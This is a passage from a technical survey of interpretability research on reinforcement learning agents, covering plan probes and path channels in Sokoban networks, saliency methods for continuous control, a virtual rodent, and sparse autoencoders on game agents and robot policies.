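The agent's network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a recurrent design from 2019. It has three layers, each with a memory that holds 32 numbers for every square of the 8 × 8 board. The layers update their memories with 3 × 3 filters, so most information moves one square per update. Before each move, the network runs all three layers three times, in rounds called ticks. Bush and colleagues trained the agent on 900,000 levels, after which it solved 97.3% of new ones.

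They trained linear probes to predict whether and from which direction the agent will later step onto each square, and whether and in which direction a box will later leave it. The possible answers are up, down, left, right and never. The correct answers come from watching the agent finish the level.

The memory probe uses only the 32 numbers the network stores at one square. With five possible answers, it has 5 × 32 = 160 weights, too few to solve the puzzle itself. It did far better than a probe given the square's raw contents. Adding the numbers from the eight neighboring squares hardly improved it, which suggests that the network stores each planned move at the square where the move will happen.

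In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained similar probes on another DRC and tested them on hard levels. The F1 score was 86.4% for box directions and 72.3% for agent directions. The box probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance.

Bush and colleagues drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board, and the arrows formed routes. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the network sometimes abandoned a route or reassigned a box to another target. When the agent had to stand still for its first five steps, the arrows became more accurate over the 15 extra ticks.

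Extra time also helps the agent play. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) report that making it stand still for six steps raised its success rate by 4.7%. Without the wait, the agent often begins a level by walking in a loop without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. The forced wait eliminated about 75% of these early loops, so most of them probably give the network time to finish its plan.

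### Editing a planned route

To test whether the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the agent's memory at positions along the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the edits with random vectors of similar size.

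| Layer edited | Agent's route: probe vectors | Agent's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The edits were much less reliable on standard hard levels, where Taufeeque and colleagues tried to change single moves in 2024. Box edits had the intended effect 49.3% of the time and agent edits only 7.1%. Some edits failed because the new move would have trapped a box. When the researchers tried every alternative direction and counted a success if any worked without trapping a box, the rates rose to 82.5% and 20.7%.

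The difference in levels probably explains why agent edits worked so well in one study and so badly in the other. Bush and colleagues designed levels where the agent could choose its route to the boxes. In a hard level, the planned box moves largely determine the agent's route, so changing only the route conflicts with the rest of the plan. Even within one game, a method's success rate can depend heavily on the test levels.

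### One box and two routes

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues read the plan without probes. They inspected all 96 channels of the network from the 2024 study and identified 59 path channels, which store future moves. For example, a "box down" channel is active at each square from which the agent will push a box down. Some of the other 37 channels store the next action or the positions of targets, but the researchers could not identify a meaning for 21 of them.

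The table shows which box channels become active at each square of an open board when a box is two rows above and two columns to the left of a target.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | Box: down and right | Right | Down |
| Row 2 | Down | | Down |
| Row 3 | Right | Right | Target |

The network first detects the box and the target. It activates "down" and "right" at the box's square. It also marks row 3, column 2 ("right") and row 2, column 3 ("down"), the two squares from which one push would move the box onto the target.

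Filters that the researchers call plan extension kernels then lengthen each line by one square. From the box, "down" spreads to row 2, column 1, and "right" spreads to row 1, column 2. From the target, "right" spreads back to row 3, column 1, and "down" spreads back to row 1, column 3, which completes both routes.

The two routes conflict only at the box's square, where the "down" and "right" channels inhibit each other. Suppose "down" starts at 0.6 and "right" at 0.5, and each update multiplies a channel's value by 1.5 and subtracts the other channel's previous value. The values become 0.40 and 0.15 after one update, then 0.45 and −0.18 after two. The extension kernels then spread the negative value along the rejected route and erase it. Walls also produce negative values, so the same process lets the network back out of a dead end.

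Taufeeque and colleagues observed this in the real network on a board with two equally good routes. Both were visible by the second tick of the first step, and the network had chosen one by the end of the second step. On a similar board, deleting the filters that connect the "down" and "right" channels left both routes active.

Other interventions support the channel labels. Erasing what the path channels had carried over from earlier steps reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels and 41.3% for a random set of 37 path channels. Editing the box channels changed the agent's action as intended in 86.3% of cases, slightly more than the 82.5% with the 2024 probe. For agent movement, channel edits worked in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the probe.

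If the network keeps whichever route connects first, it should prefer short routes only because they usually take fewer updates to complete. To test this, the researchers placed two unfinished routes in the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares missing. The agent took the longer route. When the longer route had three squares missing and the shorter one had two, the agent took the shorter route.

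Taufeeque and colleagues found path channels, extension kernels and inhibition between directions in four more networks trained from different random seeds. Their account still doesn't explain how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another, or why a small change to an irrelevant obstacle sometimes changes the plan. Some labels also describe their channels only loosely. A linear model based on the board's contents and future moves had a correlation of 66.4% with the box channels, but only 48.0% with channels that combine several directions, not much above the 40.2% for channels without a label. They consider these figures lower bounds, because the model leaves out rejected plans.

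### Separating the grid from the network and the levels

Something other than the grid may have made these agents legible. They trained on 100,000 or 900,000 levels, and CoinRun features were mostly legible at 10,000 levels. The diversity hypothesis would therefore predict legible features here too. None of the maze and Sokoban studies varied the number of training levels. The DRC also has a memory that matches the board square for square.

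Bush and colleagues kept the game but changed the network, training a ResNet (a convolutional network without recurrence) on Sokoban. Probes could again read planned moves at single squares, and the plans improved from layer to layer instead of from tick to tick. Edits in the first layer redirected both agents and boxes, although the researchers had to make the vectors four times as strong.

In the ResNet that Taufeeque and colleagues trained in 2024, a box probe that read all layers together scored 84.5%, while the best single-layer probe scored 63.9%. A plan can therefore be readable without recurrence, though it may be spread over more layers. Both ResNets preserve the layout of the board, so these results don't show whether a readable plan requires that layout.

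The maze network matches its environment's grid less closely. Its input is a 64 × 64 image of a 25 × 25 grid, and its cheese channels are 16 × 16, so no activation corresponds to exactly one square. The approximate match was still enough to locate the cheese.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, a language model that received a description of a grid and had to navigate to a goal. The model's layers are not laid out like a board, with a separate activation for each square, so the researchers gave their probes a square's coordinates along with the model's activations. The probes could roughly locate the agent and the goal, but their exact accuracy fell as the grid grew. Information about a grid can thus be recovered from a network that doesn't share its layout, but it is less precise and harder to find. The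 experiment tested for what was on each square, not for planned moves, so its results are not directly comparable with those from Sokoban.

The most useful comparison tests the same network design in a different game. Bush and colleagues also trained a DRC on Mini PacMan, where the agent eats food and avoids ghosts on a 13 × 13 board. As in Sokoban, the agent had a grid, varied levels (a program generates a new maze for every episode) and a memory that matched the grid. Yet the probe for the agent's future direction, which had worked in Sokoban, found little.

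After some experimentation, the researchers could decode which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps. Directions were much easier to decode from a square and its neighbors than from the square alone. The agent seemed to plan toward a nearby pill or an edible ghost and often changed large parts of its plan, so a fixed limit of 16 steps only approximates what the network represents. These results are preliminary and include no interventions, but they show that a method can need redesigning to transfer from one grid game to another.

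The difference may come from how far ahead an agent can plan in each game. In Sokoban, nothing moves unless the agent moves it, and a level ends when the boxes are in place, so one plan can cover the rest of the level. In Mini PacMan, ghosts chase the agent, and new food appears when the agent clears the board.

### Larger boards and other layouts

Testing on larger boards shows whether the network learned a general procedure or one tied to the size of its training boards. A DRC's filters can process a board of any size, but its final layers can't, so in 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues replaced those layers with a probe that predicts the next action. The modified network solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than 10 × 10 in both dimensions, compared with 221 of 486 that fitted within the original size, though larger levels also tend to be harder in other ways. On a simple zigzag corridor,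 the network succeeded up to 15 × 15 and failed from 16 × 16 on.

This failure occurs because activations in the path channels fade as a route grows longer. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the memory-update weights by 1.2 in 2025, the network solved zigzags up to 25 × 25 and another type of level at 40 × 40. Their main text gives the factor as 1.4, but according to the appendix, 1.2 worked and the plan got stuck in a loop at 1.4. The improvement is strong evidence that they understood the mechanism, but it doesn't show that the grid made it easier to find.

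*From Memories to Maps* (2025) compares transformer agents in a grid world with others in tree-shaped mazes. As the grid agents gained experience within a task, their activations for different squares came to form a map of the grid. In the tree-shaped mazes, the activations formed a branching structure that roughly matched the maze. Networks can therefore reflect the layout of an environment that isn't a square grid. But these structures show how whole states relate to each other, which is weaker evidence of legibility than a labeled channel that researchers have edited successfully.

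Two experiments on Sokoban would distinguish between the remaining explanations. Training DRCs on 100, 10,000 and 900,000 levels and applying the same probes and edits to each would isolate the effect of level diversity. Training a fully connected network on the same levels would remove the match between the layout of the board and that of the network's memory without changing the game. Bush and colleagues doubt that square-by-square probes would suit fully connected agents in environments without a grid, because such agents are unlikely to store information by location.

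### What the probes were told to find

Researchers have to choose in advance what a probe will predict. Good choices are easy to guess in Sokoban, since anyone who plays it can see that the direction of each push matters. A probe can also learn from channels that only correlate with the plan, and Taufeeque and colleagues use this to explain why editing path channels worked better than editing along probe vectors.

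Failing to find something with a probe is even weaker evidence. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues probed for a representation of each competing plan's value, found none, and tentatively concluded that the network did not compare plans. The following year, an analysis of the weights showed that path channels for different directions compete. The network chooses between routes through the strength of the path activations themselves, which the earlier value probe was not designed to detect.

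AI agents doing research face the same difficulty. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave teams of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it formed plans, without showing them the results of Bush and colleagues. On average, the teams recovered 75.8% of the 11 main findings from Bush and colleagues' paper. They found most of the probing results but missed that the network plans from both the boxes and the targets. Rival AI systems recovered between 6.1% and 19.2%, and Du and Chung attribute much of this failure to the systems choosing unsuitable probing targets early on. The language models behind Du and Chung's teams came out after the original paper, so their training data may have included information about it that helped them.

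## Continuous control: joint readings, camera images and distributed activity

In Sokoban, researchers could read an agent's plan square by square, but a simulated body has no such grid, and its joint angles and velocities vary continuously. Some researchers have looked for rules that describe single neurons in agents controlling such bodies, and others have compared the activity of whole layers with the bodies' movements.

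### Explaining a torque

Suppose an agent balances a pendulum. It receives the angle θ from upright and the angular velocity ω, and it outputs

torque = −10θ − 2ω.

When θ = 0.1 and ω = −0.5, the pendulum is leaning to one side but already swinging back. The angle contributes −1 to the torque and the velocity contributes +1, so the torque is zero. Both inputs affect the torque, but calculating each one's percentage of it would mean dividing by zero. Changing one input at a time shows their effects, since the torque would be +1 if θ were zero and −1 if ω were zero.

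The attributions also depend on where the angle is measured from. Let φ = θ + π be the angle from the hanging position. The same controller is then −10(φ − π) − 2ω. With a baseline of zero for both inputs, integrated gradients assigns −32.4 to the angle instead of −1, because the baseline is now a hanging pendulum, to which the controller would apply a torque of 31.4. Black often means that nothing is there on an Atari screen, but an angle of zero is still a posture, so the researcher has to choose which posture to compare with.

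An Atari agent picks one action from a short list, so a method such as SARFA can explain why the agent chose that action over the others. An agent controlling a body instead sets many torques at once, and each can take any value in a continuous range. *A computational model of learning flexible navigation in a maze* uses a simulated rat with 148 body readings and 38 torques, so there are 5,624 contributions of a reading to a torque at every time step.

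One way around this is to explain the critic, a network that estimates the action-value Q(s,a) and takes the torques as part of its input. Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues (2022), in *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning*, compute saliency maps from the gradient ∂Q(s,a)/∂s. This gives one map for the whole set of torques, but it may not explain why the agent chose them. Suppose the pendulum's critic is

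Q(s,a) = V(s) − (a + 10θ + 2ω)².

The best torque is again −10θ − 2ω. At that torque, the squared term and its gradient are both zero, so ∂Q/∂s equals ∂V/∂s. The map therefore shows how the angle and velocity affect the value of the state, but not how they determine the torque. The same holds for any smooth critic at its best action. To explain the torque, a researcher has to attribute the policy's output to the angle and velocity.

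### Fitting rules to single neurons

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, look for neurons whose activity follows short rules about the state of the body. They run a trained policy and, for each neuron, fit a decision tree that predicts its activation from the state. Each path through the tree is a list of conditions, for example that the angle is below one threshold and the velocity above another. Nobody can list an agent's true behaviors in advance, so they treat these paths as the behaviors and score the neurons against them:

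- Variance measures how much a neuron's activation changes while the state stays on one path. Lower is better.
- The mutual information gap measures how much more the best neuron reveals about a path than the second-best neuron does.
- Modularity is high if each neuron reveals a lot about one path and little about the rest.

Without the correction for overlapping paths, the gap for one path is (I₁ − I₂)/H, where I₁ and I₂ are the information that the best two neurons give about the path and H is the path's entropy. A path that applies half the time has an entropy of 1 bit. If the best neuron gives 0.6 bits about it and the next gives 0.2, the gap is 0.4. If both give 0.6, the gap is zero, even though either neuron might be easy to describe. The score is therefore lower for networks in which several neurons carry the same information.

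The study compared six small network designs on three tasks. In two, a pendulum and the running robot HalfCheetah, the agents learned with PPO from joint readings. In the third, networks learned to steer a car from camera images through supervised learning, by copying about 200,000 recorded examples. The table gives the gap and the average number of paths per neuron. Fewer paths make a shorter explanation.

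| Network | HalfCheetah: gap | HalfCheetah: paths | Driving: gap | Driving: paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.18 | 5.66 | 0.14 | 4.88 |
| GRU | 0.18 | 5.78 | 0.16 | 3.88 |
| LSTM | 0.15 | 5.62 | 0.20 | 4.25 |
| ODE-RNN | 0.19 | 6.00 | 0.16 | 5.25 |
| CfC | 0.16 | 5.94 | 0.14 | 5.50 |
| Neural circuit policy | 0.22 | 3.94 | 0.39 | 4.12 |

Neural circuit policies, which are sparsely connected recurrent networks, had the largest gap in both tasks. Wang and colleagues report that these policies also did best on the pendulum. The effect of the environment depended on the network's design. In fully connected networks, the gap fell from 0.30 on the pendulum to 0.18 on HalfCheetah and 0.14 in driving, while in neural circuit policies it was larger in driving than on HalfCheetah. Comparisons between tasks are rough, because the layers differed in size and a larger layer is more likely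 to have a close second-best neuron.

Some neurons have appealing descriptions. On the pendulum, different neurons roughly divided the possible states into quadrants. On HalfCheetah, one neuron's activity followed the phases of the stride, with the position of the back thigh and the speed of the front shin indicating when the feet were on the ground. Another neuron was most active when a foot touched down too early or the robot began to flip forward. In driving, one neuron's activity distinguished several situations in which the car was to the right of the lane's center.

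Wang and colleagues consider a neuron understood when a short rule matches its activity. These rules were often wrong when used to infer the state from a neuron's activation. On average, the true state satisfied only 47% of the inferred conditions for neural circuit policies on the pendulum and 59% on HalfCheetah, where guessing the direction of each threshold at random would be right 50% of the time. The other designs did worse.

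Wang and colleagues argue that the mutual information gap predicts how easily people understand a policy, since it correlates with the number and length of the paths in the trees used to explain the policy. An earlier study found that people take longer over larger explanations, but theirs had no human participants. The gap and the size of the explanation also come from the same trees, so they may correlate partly for that reason. The correlation was highest in driving, at up to 0.77, but with only six networks, that value isn't statistically significant. They also didn't switch off the stride neuron to see whether the robot stumbled, so the neuron's label remains a hypothesis.

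### A virtual rat with four tasks

Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Neuroethology of a Virtual Rodent*, studied whole layers instead, with methods neuroscientists use on animals. They built a simulated rat from measurements of real ones, with 38 controllable degrees of freedom, a camera on its head and sensors for posture and touch. One network learned four tasks: running along a corridor with gaps, collecting orbs in a maze, climbing out of a hilly bowl, and touching an orb twice with a forepaw, 800 milliseconds apart. The network received no signal identifying the task.

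The network has a recurrent core, which only the training of the value function changes, and one to three recurrent policy layers, which produce the movements. To find out what each part represents, Merel and colleagues sorted moments of behavior into 50 clusters and computed two tables of similarities between clusters. One table, K, compares the network's average activity in each pair of clusters, and the other, L, compares the movements. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures how well the centered tables match:

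CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖),

where ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of K's squared entries. A value of 1 means that the layer treats behaviors as similar exactly when the movements are similar.

CKA ignores which neuron encodes what. Suppose one neuron encodes speed and another height, so that running is (1, 0) and rearing up is (0, 1). In a second network, each neuron encodes a mixture of speed and height, and the same behaviors are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The similarities between behaviors are the same in both networks, so CKA can't distinguish them. Decision trees fitted to single neurons would have simple rules in the first network and more complicated ones in the second. A layer can therefore represent the body well even if none of its neurons is easy to interpret on its own.

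The policy layers' activity matched fast movements (5 to 25 cycles per second) better than the core's did. The core's match was moderate overall, but stronger for slow movements. Both matched posture and behavior better than joint forces, even in the layer closest to the output. The policy layers also represented a behavior such as running similarly across tasks, while the core's activity was largely distinct for each task. Networks with a single policy layer reused their representations the most, perhaps because they had less room for separate ones.

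Merel and colleagues then found that between the two taps, neurons in every layer peaked one after another, together covering the whole interval. The sequences repeated each time the rat performed the behavior, and in the policy layers the order during running was largely the same across tasks. Without this consistency, a plot of neurons sorted by peak time would prove little, because such sorting produces an orderly diagonal from almost any data.

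They used jPCA to look for cycles. This method finds planes in which a layer's activity rotates. In the simplest case, two combined signals x and y follow dx/dt = −ky and dy/dt = kx, so the point (x, y) circles at a speed set by k. Rotations were slower in the core than in the policy layers. In the two-tap task, the fastest policy rotation followed the phase of the running stride, and the fastest core rotation coincided with the approach to the reward. The legs move in cycles and the network receives their positions at every step, so some stride rotation would appear even if the layer only passed those positions on.

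Interventions gave more direct evidence. When Merel and colleagues held 64 of the 128 neurons in the last policy layer at their average values, the rat could no longer perform its spinning jump to reach the orb. When they did the same to core neurons, it still jumped but sometimes missed the orb. Replaying recorded activity in a policy layer sometimes made the rat spin, depending on its posture, while replaying core activity rarely did and instead produced sporadic dashes. They held neurons at their average values in only two trained networks.

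These results support labels for layers, such as "produces movements", but not for individual features. The designers had trained the core to predict value and the policy layers to move the body. Merel and colleagues judged their methods partly by whether they could recover this division, and the methods did. A network designed without such a division might be harder to describe.

### Comparison with real rats

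In *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours*, Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2024) trained a virtual rat to imitate movements recorded from real rats. Its network had to solve an inverse dynamics problem, working out which forces would produce a given movement. According to the review *Embodied sensorimotor control*, the network's activity fitted recordings from the real rats' motor cortex and dorsal striatum better than alternative models did.

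*Author Correction* (Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues, 2025) reports a bug in the code that processed those recordings. The bug made some cells' signals drop out briefly, so the quality filters excluded well-tracked cells. The researchers fixed the code and repeated the analysis.

Here, understanding means predicting brain activity. A network can do that even if no one can describe what its own neurons do, so the result is little evidence that the network is legible. The network is useful because it is easier to manipulate than a brain. Wang-Chen and Ramdya (2026) point out in *The embodied brain* that experimenters usually have to stimulate or silence either a small group of neurons or a broad region of the brain, whereas they can change anything in a simulated network and body.

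### The same movement on a different floor

Many control agents receive camera images as input, like the simulated car for which Rupprecht and colleagues generated images. Researchers can then overlay heatmaps on the input again. The physics engine also lets them change the camera image without changing the body or its movements, which is hard to do in a game like CoinRun.

Grigsby and Qi (2020), in *Measuring Visual Generalization in Continuous Control from Pixels*, did this with the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated bodies. They trained agents on the default scenery with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns a policy and a critic, then tested the agents with 100 random versions of each visual property. One group trained on randomly cropped images, and another on images with both random crops and random colors. The table gives average scores out of 1,000 in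 two tasks, catching a ball in a cup and making a two-legged walker walk.

| What changed | Ball: crops | Ball: crops and colors | Walker: crops | Walker: crops and colors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 935 | 956 | 919 | 925 |
| Lighting | 919 | 955 | 830 | 905 |
| Camera position | 873 | 890 | 518 | 460 |
| Body color | 261 | 928 | 551 | 853 |
| Floor | 147 | 949 | 31 | 535 |
| Background | 119 | 509 | 106 | 240 |
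| Everything | 103 | 322 | 28 | 72 |

The two groups performed almost equally well in the training scenery, but a new floor ruined the first group's performance in the ball task and didn't affect the second group's. Grigsby and Qi also made heatmaps for this task by averaging the activations of all channels in a convolutional layer. On the default checkerboard floor, both agents' maps highlighted the path of the ball and the nearest edge of the cup. On a concrete floor, the agent trained only with crops had a map that also highlighted the floor, while the other agent's map still highlighted the ball and cup. The maps from the training scenery therefore didn't show that the agents would differ on a new floor.

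These heatmaps come from a single task and show where a layer is active, which may not be what determines the torque. In a second, stronger test, Grigsby and Qi rendered one state of the ball task with hundreds of different floors and measured how much the encoder's output varied. Because the state stayed the same, any variation was a response to the floor. Averaged over five agents of each kind, the output varied much less in agents trained with random color changes than in agents trained without them.

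### Training an agent on its own maps

Bertoin and colleagues tried to prevent this problem by making saliency maps part of training. Their saliency-guided Q-network (SGQN) computes a map of Q(s,a) and turns it into a mask M that keeps only the highest-ranked pixels. An added loss penalizes

[Q(s,a) − Q(s ⊙ M, a)]²,

so the critic learns to give the same value when it sees only those pixels. A second loss trains the network to predict its own mask from an altered version of the image, in which another picture is blended with the scene.

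SGQN was tested on the DMControl generalization benchmark, where agents train on one background and are then tested on new ones. In its "video hard" setting, natural videos replace the background, the ground and the shadows. The table shows average scores over five tasks.

| Agent | Training scenery | Video hard |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 543 | 126 |
| SAC with the masking loss | 781 | 362 |
| SAC with the prediction loss | 940 | 375 |
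| SGQN (both losses) | 938 | 747 |

Bertoin and colleagues show that the masking loss makes the maps sharper. Adding it to the prediction loss barely changed the score in the training scenery (940 and 938). Agents that perform equally well in the same environment can therefore have maps of different clarity because they were trained differently.

For the same reason, SGQN's tidy maps are weak evidence about ordinary agents. An ordinary critic can use the whole image, while SGQN trains its critic to rely only on the pixels its map selects. Hiding the other pixels is a common test of a map's fidelity, so SGQN agents are in effect trained for that test. The maps also come from guided backpropagation, which failed Adebayo and colleagues' randomization test. SGQN's losses may make the maps more accurate by changing the network to fit them, but that wouldn't make guided backpropagation accurate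 on a network trained without those losses.

Bertoin and colleagues acknowledge that SGQN's maps reflect a human idea of how a visual policy should work, and that the method assumes the first maps are reasonably good. If an early map highlighted a shadow that always moves with the body, the masking loss could strengthen the agent's reliance on the shadow.

Sun, Tu and colleagues (*Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, 2025) found that the saliency maps of SGQN and other agents still moved to different regions when the background changed. Their method, SCPL, applies the masking loss to both original and altered images and trains the policy to choose similar actions for both. Its average video-hard score was 853, compared with 747 for SGQN.

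They also scored how well the maps picked out task-relevant regions on changed backgrounds. SCPL had an F1 score of 0.57. SGQN and SVEA, an earlier method that doesn't train on saliency maps, both had 0.46, although SGQN was far more robust, scoring 747 on video-hard against SVEA's 467. The F1 score here measures agreement with a human judgment of what is relevant, so an accurate map of an agent that relies on the floor would score badly.

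### Filtering the image before the network sees it

*TaskSense*, by Islam and Huber (2026), builds the map into the agent. It extends DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and trains inside it. TaskSense divides each image into an 8 × 8 grid and dims each tile by a learned amount before the image reaches the network. It computes these amounts from its memory of earlier steps, before processing the new image. One loss rewards dimming as much as possible. Another trains the network to infer the agent's last action from the change between two filtered images, which keeps TaskSense from dimming everything.

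Islam and Huber tested TaskSense on a harder version of the Distracting Control Suite, in which the background switches to a random video frame at every step. Over six tasks, TaskSense averaged 490 and DreamerV3 averaged 397. On the same tasks with plain backgrounds, TaskSense averaged 708, below DreamerV3's 777, and most of the difference came from a running task. These scores can't be compared with those of SGQN and SCPL because the tasks and backgrounds are different.

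In Cheetah Run, a task similar to HalfCheetah, the maps highlighted the legs but not the torso or background, with or without distractions. When Islam and Huber removed the loss for inferring the last action, the highlighted area became diffuse. The environment was the same, so the loss produced the focused maps. It directly favors the legs because their movement reveals which torques the agent has just applied. Islam and Huber note that the parts of an image that reveal the last action may not be those that matter most for future reward.

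Dimming limits what the later layers receive, so these maps are more closely tied to the computation than a heatmap drawn afterward. But they describe the filter, which DreamerV3 lacks. An agent without one might run just as well while relying on the torso, the floor or the whole outline of the body.

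## Sparse autoencoders on game agents and robot policies

In agents that control bodies, short rules for single neurons were often inaccurate, and measurements of whole layers did not identify individual features. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for features as directions shared by several neurons. Only a few small studies have applied them to game agents. Larger studies appeared in 2026, but they examined robot policies trained on demonstrations instead of reward.

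### Three quantities in two neurons

A sparse autoencoder learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions, one per feature. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, describe the usual form. An encoder turns the activation vector x into a code f with one number per feature, and a decoder rebuilds x from the code:

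f = ReLU(Wx + b) and x̂ = c + f₁u₁ + … + fₘuₘ.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and uᵢ is the direction of feature i, with length 1. Training adjusts the weights and directions to minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + … + fₘ).

The first term penalizes reconstruction error and the second penalizes active features, so a larger λ gives a sparser code but a less accurate reconstruction. A TopK autoencoder drops the second term and keeps only the k largest numbers in the code.

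The method relies on superposition, the idea that a network can represent more quantities than it has neurons if few of them are present at once. Suppose a maze agent has two neurons and represents a ghost as (1, 0), a pill as (−0.5, 0.87) and a dead end as (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron responds to all three, so it has no simple label. An encoder can separate them by taking the dot product of the activation vector with each direction. When only the ghost is present, the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, which gives the code (1, 0, 0).

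Accurate reconstruction alone would not determine this code. The three directions add up to zero, so the code (2, 1, 1) also rebuilds (1, 0) exactly. The sparsity penalty rules out that second code because its numbers sum to 4 instead of 1.

The scheme works less well when the quantities occur together. A ghost and a pill give x = (0.5, 0.87), which this encoder turns into (0.5, 0.5, 0), with both active features at half the correct strength. If the ghost and pill always appear together, a single feature along (0.5, 0.87) reconstructs x exactly with a penalty of 1, while two separate features would incur a penalty of 2, so training favors the merged feature. An autoencoder fitted to a CoinRun agent could merge the coin and the end wall in the same way.

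### Small studies of game agents

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models* (2024), DuPlessie applied sparse autoencoders to a small DQN that had learned to play Ms. Pac-Man. The project was part of MIT PRIMES, a research program for high school students. DuPlessie expected the game to suit autoencoders because an agent might track many things in it, but few matter at any moment.

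The autoencoder used 2,048 features, 50 of them active at a time, to represent a hidden layer of 512 neurons. About 80% of the features were dead, meaning they never fired in 1,000 test games. The remaining 410 or so must fire in roughly 12% of frames on average, and DuPlessie considers features that fire in more than 10% unlikely to be interpretable.

To judge interpretability, DuPlessie checked whether the frames that activated each of several features had something in common and whether the feature's effect on the agent's choice of action made sense. One feature fired in 1.05% of frames, when Ms. Pac-Man was moving left along the bottom of the screen. It pushed the agent toward moving up or continuing left rather than turning back. DuPlessie concluded that many features, but not all, appeared interpretable. This is one person's judgment of a sample from one agent, so it gives no reliable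 estimate of how common interpretable features are.

*Characterizing Interpretable Features of Reinforcement Learning Models* (DuPlessie, 2025) compared 24 DQNs on the same game. The best agents consistently had 400 to 550 live features, and beyond a certain point, agents with fewer dead features played worse. The relationship accounted for about a third of the variation. DuPlessie suggests that the game may need only about 400 features, that the networks may avoid superposition, or that the autoencoders may generalize badly. If the networks do avoid superposition, an autoencoder has little to separate.

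In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) chose a game in which they knew what the agent had to infer. In their version of the Game of Hidden Rules, an agent moves nine objects into four buckets, and one of two hidden rules determines which bucket accepts each shape. No shape goes in the same bucket under both rules, so the response to the first move reveals which rule applies. The agent, a transformer, first learned legal moves by imitating a scripted program and then improved through reward.

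For each shape and bucket, Tan and colleagues selected the features whose firings were correct at least 80% of the time. At least one selected feature fired in 78.5% of decisions involving a given shape and in all decisions involving a given bucket. But when any feature selected for a bucket fired, the agent chose that bucket only 51.3% of the time, because each feature adds its own false positives. The autoencoder was also trained to predict the agent's action preferences, which makes features for the chosen bucket less surprising.

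A more informative feature fired when the agent began by sending a circle to bucket 1. This move succeeded about half the time, as expected for a first guess between two rules. Tan and colleagues analyzed recorded decisions and did not change any features during play, so they did not test whether the agent used the features.

### General and memorized features in robot policies

A vision-language-action model (VLA) receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. All the VLAs described here learned by imitating demonstrations. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026) studies two of them, π0.5 and OpenVLA. It uses recordings from LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, and DROID, a collection of demonstrations by real robots in many places.

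They distinguish general features from memorized ones. A general feature responds to the same kind of event, such as closing the gripper on an object, across many episodes, while a memorized feature responds to one episode, scene or narrow version of a task. Both kinds can be interpretable. In a hand-checked sample of 120 features, 95 consistently matched a recognizable event or visual state.

To sort the rest, Swann and colleagues labeled 15 general and 15 memorized features by hand for each dataset and fitted a classifier to them. For LIBERO it is

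P(general) = σ(−4.20 + 1.89o + 1.80c + 0.52a − 0.36r), with σ(y) = 1/(1 + e^(−y)).

Here c is the share of episodes in which the feature fires. The other three are averages over those episodes: o is the number of times the feature switches on, a is its peak activation, and r is the length of each burst as a share of the episode. The table adds up the results for all the backbone layers studied.

| Policy | Recorded episodes | Live features | General |
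|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | LIBERO-Goal: 428 episodes, 10 tasks | 9,389 | 42 (0.4%) |
| π0.5 | LIBERO: 1,693 episodes, 40 tasks | 7,175 | 188 (2.6%) |
| π0.5 | DROID: 2,000 episodes, 1,545 tasks | 6,649 | 719 (10.8%) |

Swann and colleagues conclude that larger and more varied training data produces a higher share of general features. Comparing OpenVLA with π0.5 gives only weak evidence for this because the model changes too. The two versions of π0.5 are easier to compare, but DROID is also much larger (about 75,000 episodes in full), shows real rather than simulated scenes, and encodes actions differently.

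The two datasets also have separate classifiers, which may account for part of the difference in the table. A feature with o = 1.5, c = 0.4, a = 0.1 and r = 0.1 gets a probability of 0.35 from the LIBERO classifier, which would count it as memorized, and 0.55 from the DROID classifier, which would count it as general. Different thresholds are defensible, since a feature that fires in 40% of DROID's episodes has to respond to more varied situations than one that fires in 40% of LIBERO's.

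The classifiers also make recognizable mistakes. One feature fired at the start of 73% of LIBERO episodes, apparently in response to the robot's starting pose, but a classifier gave it only a 0.27 probability of being general because it never fired again within an episode.

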